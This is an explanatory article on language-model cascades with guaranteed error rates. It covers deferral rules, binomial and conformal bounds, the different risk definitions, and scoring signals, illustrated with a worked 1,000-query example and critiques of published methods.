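# Model cascades with guaranteed error rates: deferring from small models to larger models or people

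## How a cascade works and what a guarantee on it rests on

A model cascade is a series of answerers, cheapest first, each of which either answers a query or passes it to the next. The answerers are usually language models of increasing size and price, though the last can be a person. A cascade is meant to save money, since small models handle much everyday traffic about as well as large ones, which cost far more. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price list, within the range of September 2026 rates, on which the most capable model costs about 25 times as much per token as the smallest. But the small model will sometimes be wrong where the large one would have been right. In a cascade with a guaranteed error rate, the designer uses labelled examples to put a statistical bound on how often wrong answers get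 through.

### From query to answer

In a cascade of two models, the small model answers every query first. A scoring function then gives that answer a numerical deferral score, such as the probability that the model assigned to what it wrote. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets the small model's answer and the large model never runs. Otherwise, the system sets the answer aside and sends the query to the large model. This hand-over is called a deferral, and a stage's deferral rate is the share of all queries that it hands over.

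Longer cascades repeat the same step. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for any number of classifiers. The cascade uses the prediction of the first model whose confidence exceeds its threshold, and the last model has no threshold because no model comes after it. Some other designs give the last model a threshold too. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the system discards a query when even the strongest model lacks confidence. Such a query needs a fallback policy for what the user gets instead.

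Suppose a cascade receives 1,000 queries whose right answers are known. Its small model costs 1 unit per call and its large model costs 10. The small model's score passes the threshold on 600 queries, and the other 400 go to the large model. For comparison, suppose the large model also answers those 600.

| Queries | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted, both models right | 572 |
| Accepted, only the small model wrong | 12 |
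| Accepted, only the large model wrong | 10 |
| Accepted, both models wrong | 6 |
| Deferred, large model right | 340 |
| Deferred, large model wrong | 60 |

The small model is wrong on 18 of the 600 answers it keeps, and the large model would have been wrong on 16 of them. The cascade therefore gives 18 + 60 = 78 wrong answers, against 76 if every query had gone to the large model. The small model runs 1,000 times and the large one 400 times, for a total cost of 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 units, where the large model alone would have cost 10,000. The cascade halves the cost and adds a net two errors. It gets twelve queries wrong that the large model would have answered correctly, and ten right that the large model would have gotten wrong.

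### Routers and abstaining models

A router also divides queries between models, but it does so before any model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, explain that a router makes one decision from the query alone, while a cascade tries the small model and escalates if the response looks inadequate. The router is cheaper for the same split. If it could identify the same 400 hard queries in advance, the bill in the example would fall from 5,000 to 4,600 units (ignoring the cost of the router itself), because the small model would not run on those queries. But the router has less information. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, point out that a router cannot revise its choice after a poor response, and an ordinary cascade cannot skip a stage or change the order of its models. Their own system uses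 cascade routing, a hybrid approach that decides after every response whether to stop and, if not, which model to call next.

An abstaining model has no next stage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function that returns either a prediction or a rejection symbol. Some abstaining models filter out unsuitable inputs before the predictor runs, much as a router would. Others inspect the predictor's output, as a cascade does. In the example, an abstaining small model would leave 400 queries unanswered and make 18 errors on the 600 it answered. A cascade answers those 400 as well, and 60 of the answers are wrong. A guarantee proved for an abstaining model therefore covers only some of the answers that a cascade's users receive.

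### Origins

The theory starts with Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave a rule for when a pattern recogniser should abstain. The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cutoff, and no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. Chow assumed that the designer knows these probabilities exactly. In real problems the designer usually does not, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes, and the rule performs poorly when the estimates are bad. Much of the later work on guarantees aims to avoid that assumption.

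The staged structure then came from computer vision. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) built a face detector with 38 stages. Almost every patch of an image contains no face, so the early stages only had to discard the obvious cases. The first classifier used two features and about 60 processor instructions. With its threshold lowered until it detected every face in a validation set, it still discarded 60% of the patches without faces. The whole detector had over 6,000 features but evaluated an average of ten per patch. An early exit in this detector always means "no face", whereas a language model that exits early can return any answer. Viola and Jones also wrote of statistical guarantees that a discarded region is unlikely to contain a face, but they only adjusted each stage until it met target rates on a validation set, which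 is weaker than a statistical guarantee.

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) brought cascades to commercial language models. They trained a small model, DistilBERT, to score how reliable an answer looked, then searched for the list of models and thresholds that gave the best average accuracy within a limit on average cost. For a set of financial headlines, the search chose three models. GPT-J answered first, and the system kept its answer if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise J1-L answered, with a cutoff of 0.37, and the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its best model because the models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. The ten queries in the example that only the large model gets wrong show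 the same effect.

Those models are now outdated, and the savings have not been as large in every setting. When Huang and colleagues compared methods on thirteen newer models and ten benchmarks, FrugalGPT's method averaged 66.4 points against 65.1 for GPT-5 alone, at nearly the same cost (124.3 against 124.8). The 2023 method also learned its thresholds from data without bounding the error rate on future queries.

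### Why a tuned threshold guarantees nothing

An engineer might try many thresholds on a set of labelled test queries, find one at which the small model is wrong on 3% of the answers it keeps, and launch with it. But the 3% comes from a single sample. If the model kept 600 answers, it made 18 errors, and a model with a true error rate of 4% would make 18 or fewer about one time in eight, so the test cannot rule out 4%. The engineer also chose this threshold from many because it did well on this sample, and some of that was luck that will not carry over to new queries.

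In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured the gap between error rates on tuning images and fresh ones, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a target of 5%, the error rate among accepted images was 4.54% on the tuning images and 4.86% on the fresh ones. The fresh figure was higher for five of the six targets they tried. Modest gaps like these are expected with thousands of accepted images; a team with a few hundred labelled queries can expect larger ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv relied instead on a calculated upper bound on the true error rate, which was 4.91% for the 5% target. For all six targets, the error on fresh images stayed below the bound.

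Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, describe the same difficulty for language models. An operator who wants to promise at most 5% wrong answers has no formula for the threshold, because the right value depends on the joint distribution of queries, confidence and correctness, which is unknown. They conclude that no confidence threshold gives a formal bound on accuracy, which is true of thresholds picked by a sweep but not of all thresholds. Wu and colleagues get a guarantee with an ordinary confidence threshold by selecting it with an upper bound of the kind Geifman and El-Yaniv used.

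### Calibration data and the binomial bound

The operator derives such a bound from a calibration set, a set of labelled queries kept out of training and reserved for setting or certifying thresholds. These queries are informative about future ones only if the two resemble each other, and exchangeability is the usual way to make this precise. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Put loosely, someone who saw the calibration queries and the next live query in a shuffled pile could not tell which one was live. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this, and so does a random sample without replacement from a finite log. Exchangeable queries may depend on one another, but each must have the same distribution. The assumption fails if the operator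 calibrates on last winter's traffic and then opens the service to a new group of customers.

Suppose the operator fixed the threshold beforehand and the 1,000 queries in the example are an independent calibration sample. Each query is either deferred, accepted and answered correctly, or accepted and answered wrongly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) shows that, given n accepted queries, the number of wrong answers among them follows a binomial distribution. It behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is the unknown true error rate on accepted queries.

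This makes it possible to ask how high the true error rate could be before so few errors became implausible. With k errors in n accepted answers and a tolerated failure probability δ, the upper bound is the value b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. Statisticians know the solution as the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a paper of 1934, and *COIN* (2025) applies it to language models that answer questions.

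For 18 errors in 600 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, b is about 4.4%. The operator can state with 95% confidence that the small model errs on at most 4.4% of the answers it keeps, although the observed rate was 3%. The same 18 errors are 1.8% of all 1,000 queries, but the error rate over all queries is a different quantity and needs its own bound. More data narrows the margin, so 180 errors in 6,000 accepted answers would give a bound of about 3.4%. With only 60 accepted answers, even zero errors would give a bound of 4.9%. Simpler formulas exist, but they use less of the information in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate, which would give 8.0% instead of 4.4% for 18 errors in 600.

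The calculation is valid for one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. Comparing several thresholds on the same data requires a correction, such as splitting δ among them, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did.

### Split conformal prediction

A different tool, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It uses a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a query, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer. The operator computes this score for the correct answer to each of n calibration queries, sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as a cutoff. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, that is the 951st smallest. For a new query, the set contains every candidate whose score does not exceed the cutoff. Under exchangeability, the score of the new query's correct answer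 is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores, so it falls within the cutoff with probability at least 95%. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce large sets. Dou and colleagues turn the method into a deferral rule by accepting an answer when it is the only one in the set. However, the 95% is an average over all queries, and accuracy could be lower on those that produce one-element sets.

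### Guarantees on average and with high probability

Split conformal prediction gives an expectation guarantee, meaning that the error rate is at most α on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, though it may be higher for the one the operator has. The binomial bound gives a high-probability guarantee, meaning that the error rate is at most α for at least a share 1 − δ of possible calibration sets.

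Angelopoulos and colleagues show how much the miss rate for a single calibration set can differ from the average. For independent data without tied scores, the share of future queries whose prediction set contains the right answer follows a Beta distribution as the calibration set varies. With 1,000 calibration queries and α = 0.05, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points and exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets. With 100 queries, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. An operator who wants the miss rate to stay at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets can use the 962nd smallest score as the cutoff instead of the 951st. This makes the prediction sets a little larger and sends more queries to the large model.

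The choice of guarantee depends on how the cascade will run. A team that recalibrates every week on fresh data can accept a guarantee that holds on average, since good and bad calibration samples offset each other over the year. A team that calibrates once and keeps the same threshold depends on a single sample, so it has more reason to accept the tradeoffs of the stronger guarantee.

Exchangeability is enough for the guarantee on the average, but the high-probability guarantee requires independent draws from a single distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress. The binomial bound requires this too. If the 600 accepted queries in the example came from a few dozen users who kept rephrasing the same questions, they would provide less information than 600 independent queries, and the true error rate could exceed 4.4% more often than the stated one time in twenty.

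## Deciding which error rate to bound

The 4.4% ceiling in the example applies to the answers the small model keeps. The operator could instead bound the errors among all queries, the errors the large model would have avoided, or the errors in everything users receive. Researchers have called each of these "risk", so two operators who promise "at most 2% risk" may be promising different things.

### Four rates from one cascade

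In the table below, "accepted" means accepted by the small model, and "wrong" describes the answer the cascade delivers. The large model is the reference model, whose answers the cascade is meant to match at lower cost.

| Quantity | Formula | In the example | A 2% promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted-error risk | P(accepted and wrong) | 18 / 1,000 = 1.8% | Kept |
| Conditional error | P(wrong, given accepted) | 18 / 600 = 3.0% | Broken |
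| Relative loss | P(wrong, and reference model right) | 12 / 1,000 = 1.2% | Kept |
| Final error | P(wrong) | 78 / 1,000 = 7.8% | Broken |

The last column treats the observed rates as the true ones, but a certificate must also allow for sampling error. At 95% confidence, with each rate bounded separately, the binomial bounds are about 2.7% for accepted-error risk, 1.9% for relative loss and 9.3% for final error. With only 1,000 labelled queries, the operator could certify relative loss at 2%, but not the other rates.

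Conditional error is accepted-error risk divided by the share of queries accepted, here 1.8% / 60% = 3%. To lower it to 2% while still accepting 600 queries, the small model could make at most 12 errors on them, an accepted-error risk of 1.2%. Final error is accepted-error risk plus the share of all queries that the small model defers and the large model gets wrong, here 1.8% + 6.0% = 7.8%.

### Errors among all queries or among accepted ones

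Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when each of the first two rates is useful. Conditional error suits a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted, because that patient only needs to know how often accepted predictions are wrong. Accepted-error risk suits someone judging the system as a whole, before anyone knows which cases it will accept.

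A bound on conditional error means little without the acceptance rate, because conditional error can be very low when the small model answers almost nothing. Suppose the operator sets a threshold so strict that the small model keeps only ten answers out of 1,000, all of them right. The conditional error is zero, but the cascade uses 1,000 units for the small model and 9,900 for the large one, a total of 10,900, compared with 10,000 for the large model alone. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes the general tradeoff, in which rejecting more inputs can lower the error rate on the rest but leaves fewer inputs answered. If the small model accepts nothing, the conditional error is zero divided by zero. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), which bounds conditional error for one model or two, notes that its guarantee is vacuous in that case.

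Accepted-error risk has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even when every answer the small model keeps is wrong. If the model keeps 20 answers out of 1,000 and gets all 20 wrong, its conditional error is 100% but its accepted-error risk is 2%, so the operator would still meet a 2% promise.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions when the operator tightens the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold removes the 100 least confident of the 600 accepted answers, and only one of those 100 was wrong. Accepted-error risk falls from 1.8% to 1.7%, but conditional error rises from 3.0% to 3.4% because 17 of the remaining 500 answers are wrong. In a two-model cascade, tightening the threshold can never raise accepted-error risk, so it is the easier rate to control.

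Accepted-error risk also depends on which stages count as accepting. The 1.8% leaves out the large model's 60 wrong answers because that model has no threshold to pass. If the operator treated it as a stage that accepts every query it receives, accepted-error risk would be 7.8%, the same as final error. The problem remains if the last model has a threshold, because some queries may then pass no threshold and receive a fallback answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts fallback answers as zero loss even when they are wrong. One version of the paper's three-model cascade had a measured risk of 27.7% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but 32.3% of the answers it delivered were wrong because the measured risk left out wrong fallback answers.

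### Errors compared with the reference model

Relative loss comes in several versions. The 1.2% in the table counts only errors on queries that the large model would have answered correctly. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), which lets a model skip its long reasoning on easier queries, uses this version for questions with checkable answers. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a system for filtering large document collections, counts every disagreement with the reference model. In the example, this adds the ten queries that only the small model got right, so the loss is at least 22 / 1,000 = 2.2%. It could be as high as 2.8% if the models also disagreed on the six queries they both got wrong. An operator could also report the net change in errors, which is 78 − 76 = 2, or 0.2%. Of these three versions, only the count of disagreements would put the example cascade over a 2% limit.

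There are good reasons to measure loss this way. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the purpose of such a system is to save computation, and that improving the strong model is a separate job. Counting disagreements is also convenient, because the operator can produce the calibration labels by running the large model and needs no human annotators. (The 1.2% version does need true answers, to establish when the large model was right.)

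The drawback is that relative loss doesn't count the reference model's own mistakes. A cascade that sends every query to the large model has a relative loss of zero, however often that model is wrong. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, one setting in *PAC Reasoning* had a relative loss of 0.6% but an accuracy of 88.7%, which is an error rate of 11.3%. A user who mistook the relative loss for the error rate would underestimate it by a factor of nearly twenty.

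A correction connects the two. Let Δ be the share of queries on which the reference model disagrees with the truth. Whenever the cascade delivers a wrong answer, either that answer differs from the reference model's, or the reference model is wrong too. The share of wrong answers therefore cannot exceed the sum of these two shares:

final error ≤ disagreement with the reference model + Δ.

Subtracting both sides from one gives the form that He and colleagues use:

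true accuracy ≥ agreement with the reference model − Δ.

In the example, suppose the models gave identical answers on the six queries they both got wrong. Agreement is then 97.8% and Δ is 7.6%, so true accuracy is at least 90.2%, compared with an actual value of 92.2%. The bound is loose because of the ten queries that only the large model gets wrong. The cascade answers them correctly, but the bound subtracts them twice, once as disagreements and once as reference errors. The 1.2% version of relative loss ignores those disagreements, so it gives a tighter lower bound of 100% − 1.2% − 7.6% = 91.2%.

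To turn this into a guarantee, the operator needs an upper bound on Δ, which requires queries with true labels. The bounds on disagreement and Δ must both hold, so if each has a 5% chance of failing, the guarantee has up to a 10% chance of failing. In the example, the upper bounds are about 3.1% for disagreement and 9.1% for Δ, so the correction gives an upper bound of 12.2% on final error with 90% confidence. Bounding final error directly on the same 1,000 labelled queries gives 9.3% with 95% confidence. An operator who has true labels for the whole calibration set is therefore better off bounding final error directly. The correction is more useful when true labels are scarce, because the operator can estimate Δ on a small labelled sample and disagreement on a much larger unlabelled one, provided both samples come from the traffic that the cascade will serve.

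Subtracting the cascade's measured accuracy from its agreement with the reference model can underestimate Δ. In the example, it gives 97.8% − 92.2% = 5.6 points, when Δ is 7.6. Queries on which the cascade is right and the reference model wrong reduce the difference, although they are reference errors too. He and colleagues point out that the difference is only a lower bound on Δ, and the correction needs an upper bound. On a set of Yelp reviews they measured a difference of −0.2 points, which cannot be Δ because a share of queries cannot be negative.

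### Correct answers kept, or kept answers correct

A paper may name the right quantity to bound but set a threshold that controls a different one. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) divide business language tasks among four models, the most expensive of which costs about 800 times as much as the cheapest. They aim for an accepted-error risk of at most 5%. For each task and model, they take 500 labelled examples, remove those the model handled badly, and sort the remaining n₀ by uncertainty. The cutoff is the value at position 0.95 × (n₀ + 1), rounded up, and the system accepts an answer if its uncertainty is no higher than the cutoff.

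This is split conformal prediction applied only to correct answers. Under exchangeability, it guarantees that

P(deferred, given correct) ≤ 5%.

That limits unnecessary escalation, which helps control cost. Guo and colleagues instead state that P(accepted and wrong) ≤ 5%, which does not follow. The calculation never uses the uncertainty scores of the wrong answers, so the rule cannot limit how many of them are accepted.

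Suppose a model gets 400 of the 500 calibration examples right and 100 wrong. The cutoff is the 381st smallest uncertainty among the correct answers, so the rule keeps 95% of them however good the uncertainty score is. If the score separates wrong answers from correct ones well, perhaps only ten wrong answers fall below the cutoff. Accepted-error risk is then 10 / 500 = 2%, and conditional error is 10 / 391, or about 2.6%. If the score is useless, wrong answers have the same distribution of uncertainties as correct ones, and about 95 of them pass. Accepted-error risk is then 19% and conditional error about 20%.

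The stated bound does hold in some cases. A model that is wrong on fewer than 5% of queries cannot have an accepted-error risk above 5%, whatever the threshold. A good enough score will also keep the risk down. Guo and colleagues report a violation rate of 4.2% with 500 calibration examples, which is within their target. If those violations are accepted wrong answers, the result is encouraging for the models and scores they tested, but it does not follow from the guarantee. They recommend using these thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in production, which is sound advice and more necessary than their formula implies.

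Applying the same idea to the wrong answers would bound the error that matters, which is accepting a wrong answer. With 100 wrong calibration answers, the operator could accept only answers whose uncertainty is below the fifth smallest among them. A new wrong answer would then be accepted with probability at most 5/101. Since the model is wrong on about 20% of queries, about 1% of all queries would get a wrong answer that is accepted. This is stricter than a 5% target requires, and it could send many queries that the model answered correctly to the next model.

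### Matching the promise to the use

**Bulk data labelling.** A team that labels 100,000 documents once will care about how many labels in the finished dataset are wrong, which final error measures. If people label everything the small model defers and the team treats their labels as correct, final error equals accepted-error risk, so the team can bound that instead. If the team would otherwise have had a large model label everything, the natural measure is disagreement with that model, along with an estimate of Δ.

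Because the team calibrates only once per job, it should ask for a high-probability guarantee. Each job can still miss its target with probability up to δ, so over 40 jobs with δ = 0.05, the expected number of misses could be as high as two.

An overall error rate is a poor guide when the team is looking for something rare. If 1% of the documents match a filter, labelling every document "no" gives an error rate of only 1% but misses every match. On one filter with few matches, He and colleagues measured an accuracy of 90.7% but a macro-F1 score of only 0.594 out of 1. Macro-F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight. A team looking for rare matches should separately bound the share of true matches that the cascade misses.

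In medical triage, a hospital should bound the conditional error on cases that a system clears without a doctor, and state the share of cases the system clears. It may also want separate limits for missed disease and false alarms, since one is usually much worse than the other.

An average over all patients is not enough here. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* that an overall guarantee allows large errors in particular groups, for example in diagnosing specific diseases. Suppose 50 of the 600 accepted cases involve a rare condition, and 12 of the 18 errors fall among them. The conditional error is then 3% overall but 24% for those patients. They propose calibrating a separate threshold for each group. They don't try to guarantee the error rate for each individual input, because that would require using the stronger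 model almost every time. However, each group needs its own data, and even with no errors in 50 accepted cases, the data support no bound lower than 5.8%.

A hospital also has a particular reason to insist on a guarantee that holds with high probability. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee in expectation for conditional error. It bounds the ratio of average accepted errors to average acceptances, with both averages taken over calibration sets, so calibration sets that lead to few acceptances carry little weight. If half of all calibration sets produce a system that clears 60% of cases with a 1% error rate, and the other half produce one that clears 2% of cases with a 20% error rate, the ratio is (0.6% + 0.4%) / (60% + 2%), or about 1.6%. That satisfies a 2% guarantee, yet half the hospitals using this procedure would be wrong about one in five of the patients they cleared.

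Users of a chat service receive every answer and rarely know which model wrote it, so final error is closest to what they experience. But many operators have already accepted the large model's mistakes and mainly want to avoid making the service noticeably worse, so relative loss is a reasonable target for them. In a customer-service pilot of RouteNLP, two experts graded 500 random responses and found 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% under the previous system. The client considered the extra 0.8 points acceptable given a 58% cut in costs.

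The experts also graded 6.4% of the responses as marginal, up from 4.4%. If those count as errors, the error rates become 9.0% and 6.2%, so the operator has to decide what an error is before choosing a limit. For open-ended writing, *PAC Reasoning* uses a graded loss that measures how far apart two answers are in meaning, based on numerical representations of the text. A limit of 0.08 on this loss does not mean that 8% of answers are wrong.

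A chat service that recalibrates often can usually accept an expectation guarantee, which lets the small model answer more queries. On the TriviaQA question set, Wang and colleagues' method accepted 9% more correct answers than methods based on high-probability bounds. Whichever guarantee the operator chooses, the limit on relative loss should be lower than the loss from letting the small model answer everything. Otherwise the operator could meet the limit without ever calling the large model.

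## Choosing the signal that decides who answers

Two cascades can have the same guaranteed error rate, yet one can cost much less to run because its score is better at identifying which answers to keep. The best possible score is known in theory, and although no real system can compute it, comparing practical scores with it shows what they leave out.

### The best possible rule

Take two fixed models, and suppose the designer knows, for each query x, the probability p_S(x) that the small model is right and the probability p_L(x) that the large model is right. Let c be the price of calling the large model, measured in errors. If a wrong answer costs the operator $1 and a call costs 5 cents, c is 0.05. Keeping the small model's answer then has an expected cost of 1 − p_S(x), and deferring has an expected cost of 1 − p_L(x) + c. The small model has already run in both cases, so its price makes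 no difference. The total cost is lowest if every query gets the cheaper option, which means deferring when

p_L(x) − p_S(x) > c.

The cascade should defer when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than c, the price of the call. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove this and also cover an operator who has a limit on the deferral rate instead of a price. Under mild conditions, each limit corresponds to some value of c, so the operator can rank queries by the gain p_L − p_S and defer from the top until the limit is reached. The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the gain and c, so mistakes on borderline queries matter little.

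| Query | Small model right | Large model right | Gain | Best decision at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 95% | 40 points | Defer |
| B | 30% | 32% | 2 points | Keep |
| C | 90% | 97% | 7 points | Defer |

No threshold on the small model's confidence produces these three decisions, even if the confidence is perfectly accurate. As the threshold rises, the cascade defers B first, then A, then C, so any threshold that defers A also wastes a call on B.

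### When the small model's confidence is enough

Confidence alone does as well as the best rule if ranking queries from lowest to highest confidence also ranks them from most to least gain. The simplest case is a large model that is equally accurate on every query, because the gain then depends only on p_S. Confidence also suffices when the large model does better on easy queries, as long as the gain still shrinks as the small model's confidence rises. Query B breaks the pattern because it is hard for both models.

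Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the exceptions on image classifiers. In one experiment the small model was a generalist and the large model was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture in ImageNet and a varying share of the other pictures. When the specialist was trained on all the other pictures too, deferring based on the small model's confidence worked about as well as a rule that also used the large model's confidence. (That rule serves only as a comparison, because it has to run the large model on every query.) When the specialist was trained on only 4% or 2% of the other pictures, using the small model's confidence alone worked less well than that rule, because the cascade sent pictures of things other than dogs to the specialist.

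Noisy labels also led to wasted deferrals. The researchers gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another image collection. The small model had low confidence on those classes, so a threshold deferred them, but the larger model did equally badly there. Confidence also did worse when some classes were rare in training but common in use, because the larger model was more accurate on the rare classes and the small model's confidence did not reflect that. Small networks trained to predict the gain from deferring did better than confidence in all three settings, but they added little when the data was clean and both models were generalists.

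Every language-model cascade probably receives some queries like B. In the example of 1,000 queries, the large model is wrong on 15% of the 400 it receives and would have been wrong on under 3% of the 600 that the small model keeps. Some of those 400 calls therefore didn't improve the answer.

### Scores from token probabilities

A classifier gives its answer a single probability. A language model gives one to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the designer has to turn this list into a score. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, start with the two obvious choices for an answer of n tokens:

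sum = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | query and earlier tokens), average = sum / n.

Summing the token log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer, which penalises length. Five tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59, while fifty tokens with probability 0.98 each have 0.36, so the sum favours the short answer even though the model was less sure of every word. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty but can hide a single doubtful word. If twenty tokens have probability 0.99 and the one that gives the date has 0.3, the average corresponds to 0.94 per token. The lowest token probability, 0.3, would expose the problem. The minimum is one of a family of quantile scores, which are computed by sorting the token probabilities and taking the value at a chosen position.

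The experiments in *Language Model Cascades* used two sizes of FLAN-T5, a model family from 2022. The table below gives the average quality of the cascade over all deferral rates, as a percentage change from deferring at random.

| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% |
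| French–English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% |

On TriviaQA the sum did much worse than deferring at random. It was useful in translation, partly because the small model's longest outputs often repeated the same text, so length was a warning sign. On questions in Swahili, the 0.8 quantile did 9.7% worse than random deferral and the sum did 9.7% better, even though the quantile looks like a safe choice in this table. A designer therefore has to test these scores on the intended task or train a rule that combines them.

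### Agreement between answers

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. An alternative is to sample one model repeatedly, or ask several small models, and measure how well the answers agree. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) uses several small models and computes each answer's average similarity in meaning to the others. If the cascade does not defer, it returns the answer with the highest average. That average is also the deferral score.

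Each cascade could use 40% of the computation that its large model, Llama 3.1 70B, would need to answer every query. On SQuAD, a reading test, agreement between three small models scored 84.3%, against 82.3% for the best token-level cascade and 82.7% for the large model alone. On translation and summarisation, agreement beat token probabilities by 0.003 or less on scales from 0 to 1. On TriviaQA, agreement scored lower than token probabilities, 75.0% against 77.6%, and the large model alone scored 80.7%. Agreement may have done worse there because TriviaQA tests facts from memory, where models with similar training data can agree on the same wrong answer.

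Measuring agreement requires running several models on every query, but they can run at the same time. On SQuAD, the cascade reached 98% of the large model's quality in 163 milliseconds per query instead of 410. The size of Dou and colleagues' prediction sets is a related signal that requires only one model.

### Why a weaker model can be the better first stage

A system can also ask the small model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "true" as the score. This is called self-verification, and models differ a lot in how well they do it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula that shows why the difference matters. Let d be the deferral rate, and let e_S and e_L be the two models' error rates over all queries. Then

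cascade error = (1 − d)·e_S + d·e_L + Cov(deferred, large model wrong) − Cov(deferred, small model wrong).

The covariance of two events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero if the events are independent. The first two terms of the formula are therefore the error rate of a cascade that defers at random. The third term is the increase in error because the deferred queries are also harder for the large model, and the last is the reduction from using the score to defer the small model's mistakes.

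Suppose the small model in the example would have been wrong on 150 of the 400 queries it defers, which makes its overall error rate 16.8%. Deferring 400 queries at random would give an error rate of 0.6 × 16.8% + 0.4 × 7.6% = 13.1%. The covariance between deferral and the small model's errors is 0.150 − 0.4 × 0.168 = 0.083, and the covariance between deferral and the large model's errors is 0.060 − 0.4 × 0.076 = 0.030. The cascade's error rate is therefore 13.1% + 3.0% − 8.3% = 7.8%, as before.

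A different small model might be wrong on 20% of all queries but detect its own mistakes better. Suppose it also defers 400 queries, including 190 of its 200 errors. If the large model again fails on 60 of the deferred queries, the new cascade makes 70 errors (10 from the small model and 60 from the large one) instead of 78, even though its small model is less accurate.

Zellinger and Thomson saw this on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, when they tried each of three models as the first stage before a stronger one, Qwen3 235B. Llama 3.1 405B made more errors on its own than Llama 3.3 70B, but it was the best first stage of the three because its deferrals had the highest covariance with its own errors. They acknowledge that Llama 405B also graded the answers, so its judgement of its own work may agree with the grades partly because both came from the same model.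 They expect this effect to be small, since the model had the reference answer when grading but not when checking itself. They also tested each cascade on only 250 questions.

They suggest judging a first stage only by the covariance with its own errors, arguing that the other covariance is much smaller in practice. In the example, the other covariance is more than a third as large, so computing both is safer.

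### Turning a score into an error probability

The best rule compares probabilities, but most raw scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.9 might go with an error rate of 5% on one task and 30% on another. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) converts scores to error rates with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the error rate does not fall as uncertainty rises. The method sorts the calibration queries by uncertainty and finds the best-fitting error rates that never decrease. If neighbouring groups of equal size have error rates of 2%, 5%, 4% and 12%, it merges the middle two at 4.5%. A new query gets the error rate of the group its score falls in.

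Kotte's raw score is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step. The test used 75,000 labelled search queries from a photo-management product, and the task was to extract details such as the camera and lens from each query. The small model had 4 billion parameters, while the large one had 12 billion and took three times as long per query. Isotonic regression cut the average difference between predicted and observed error rates from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte reports a 31% cost saving at an F1 score (a measure of extraction accuracy) of 0.91, compared with 0.932 for the large model alone.

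That figure is based on Kotte's cost formula, which counts only the large model's cost for a deferred query, even though the small model has to run first to produce the score. The reported cost of 2.08 units, with 1 unit for the small model and 3.02 for the large one, implies that about 53% of queries are deferred. Including both models' costs for deferred queries raises the total to about 2.6 units and cuts the saving to about 13%.

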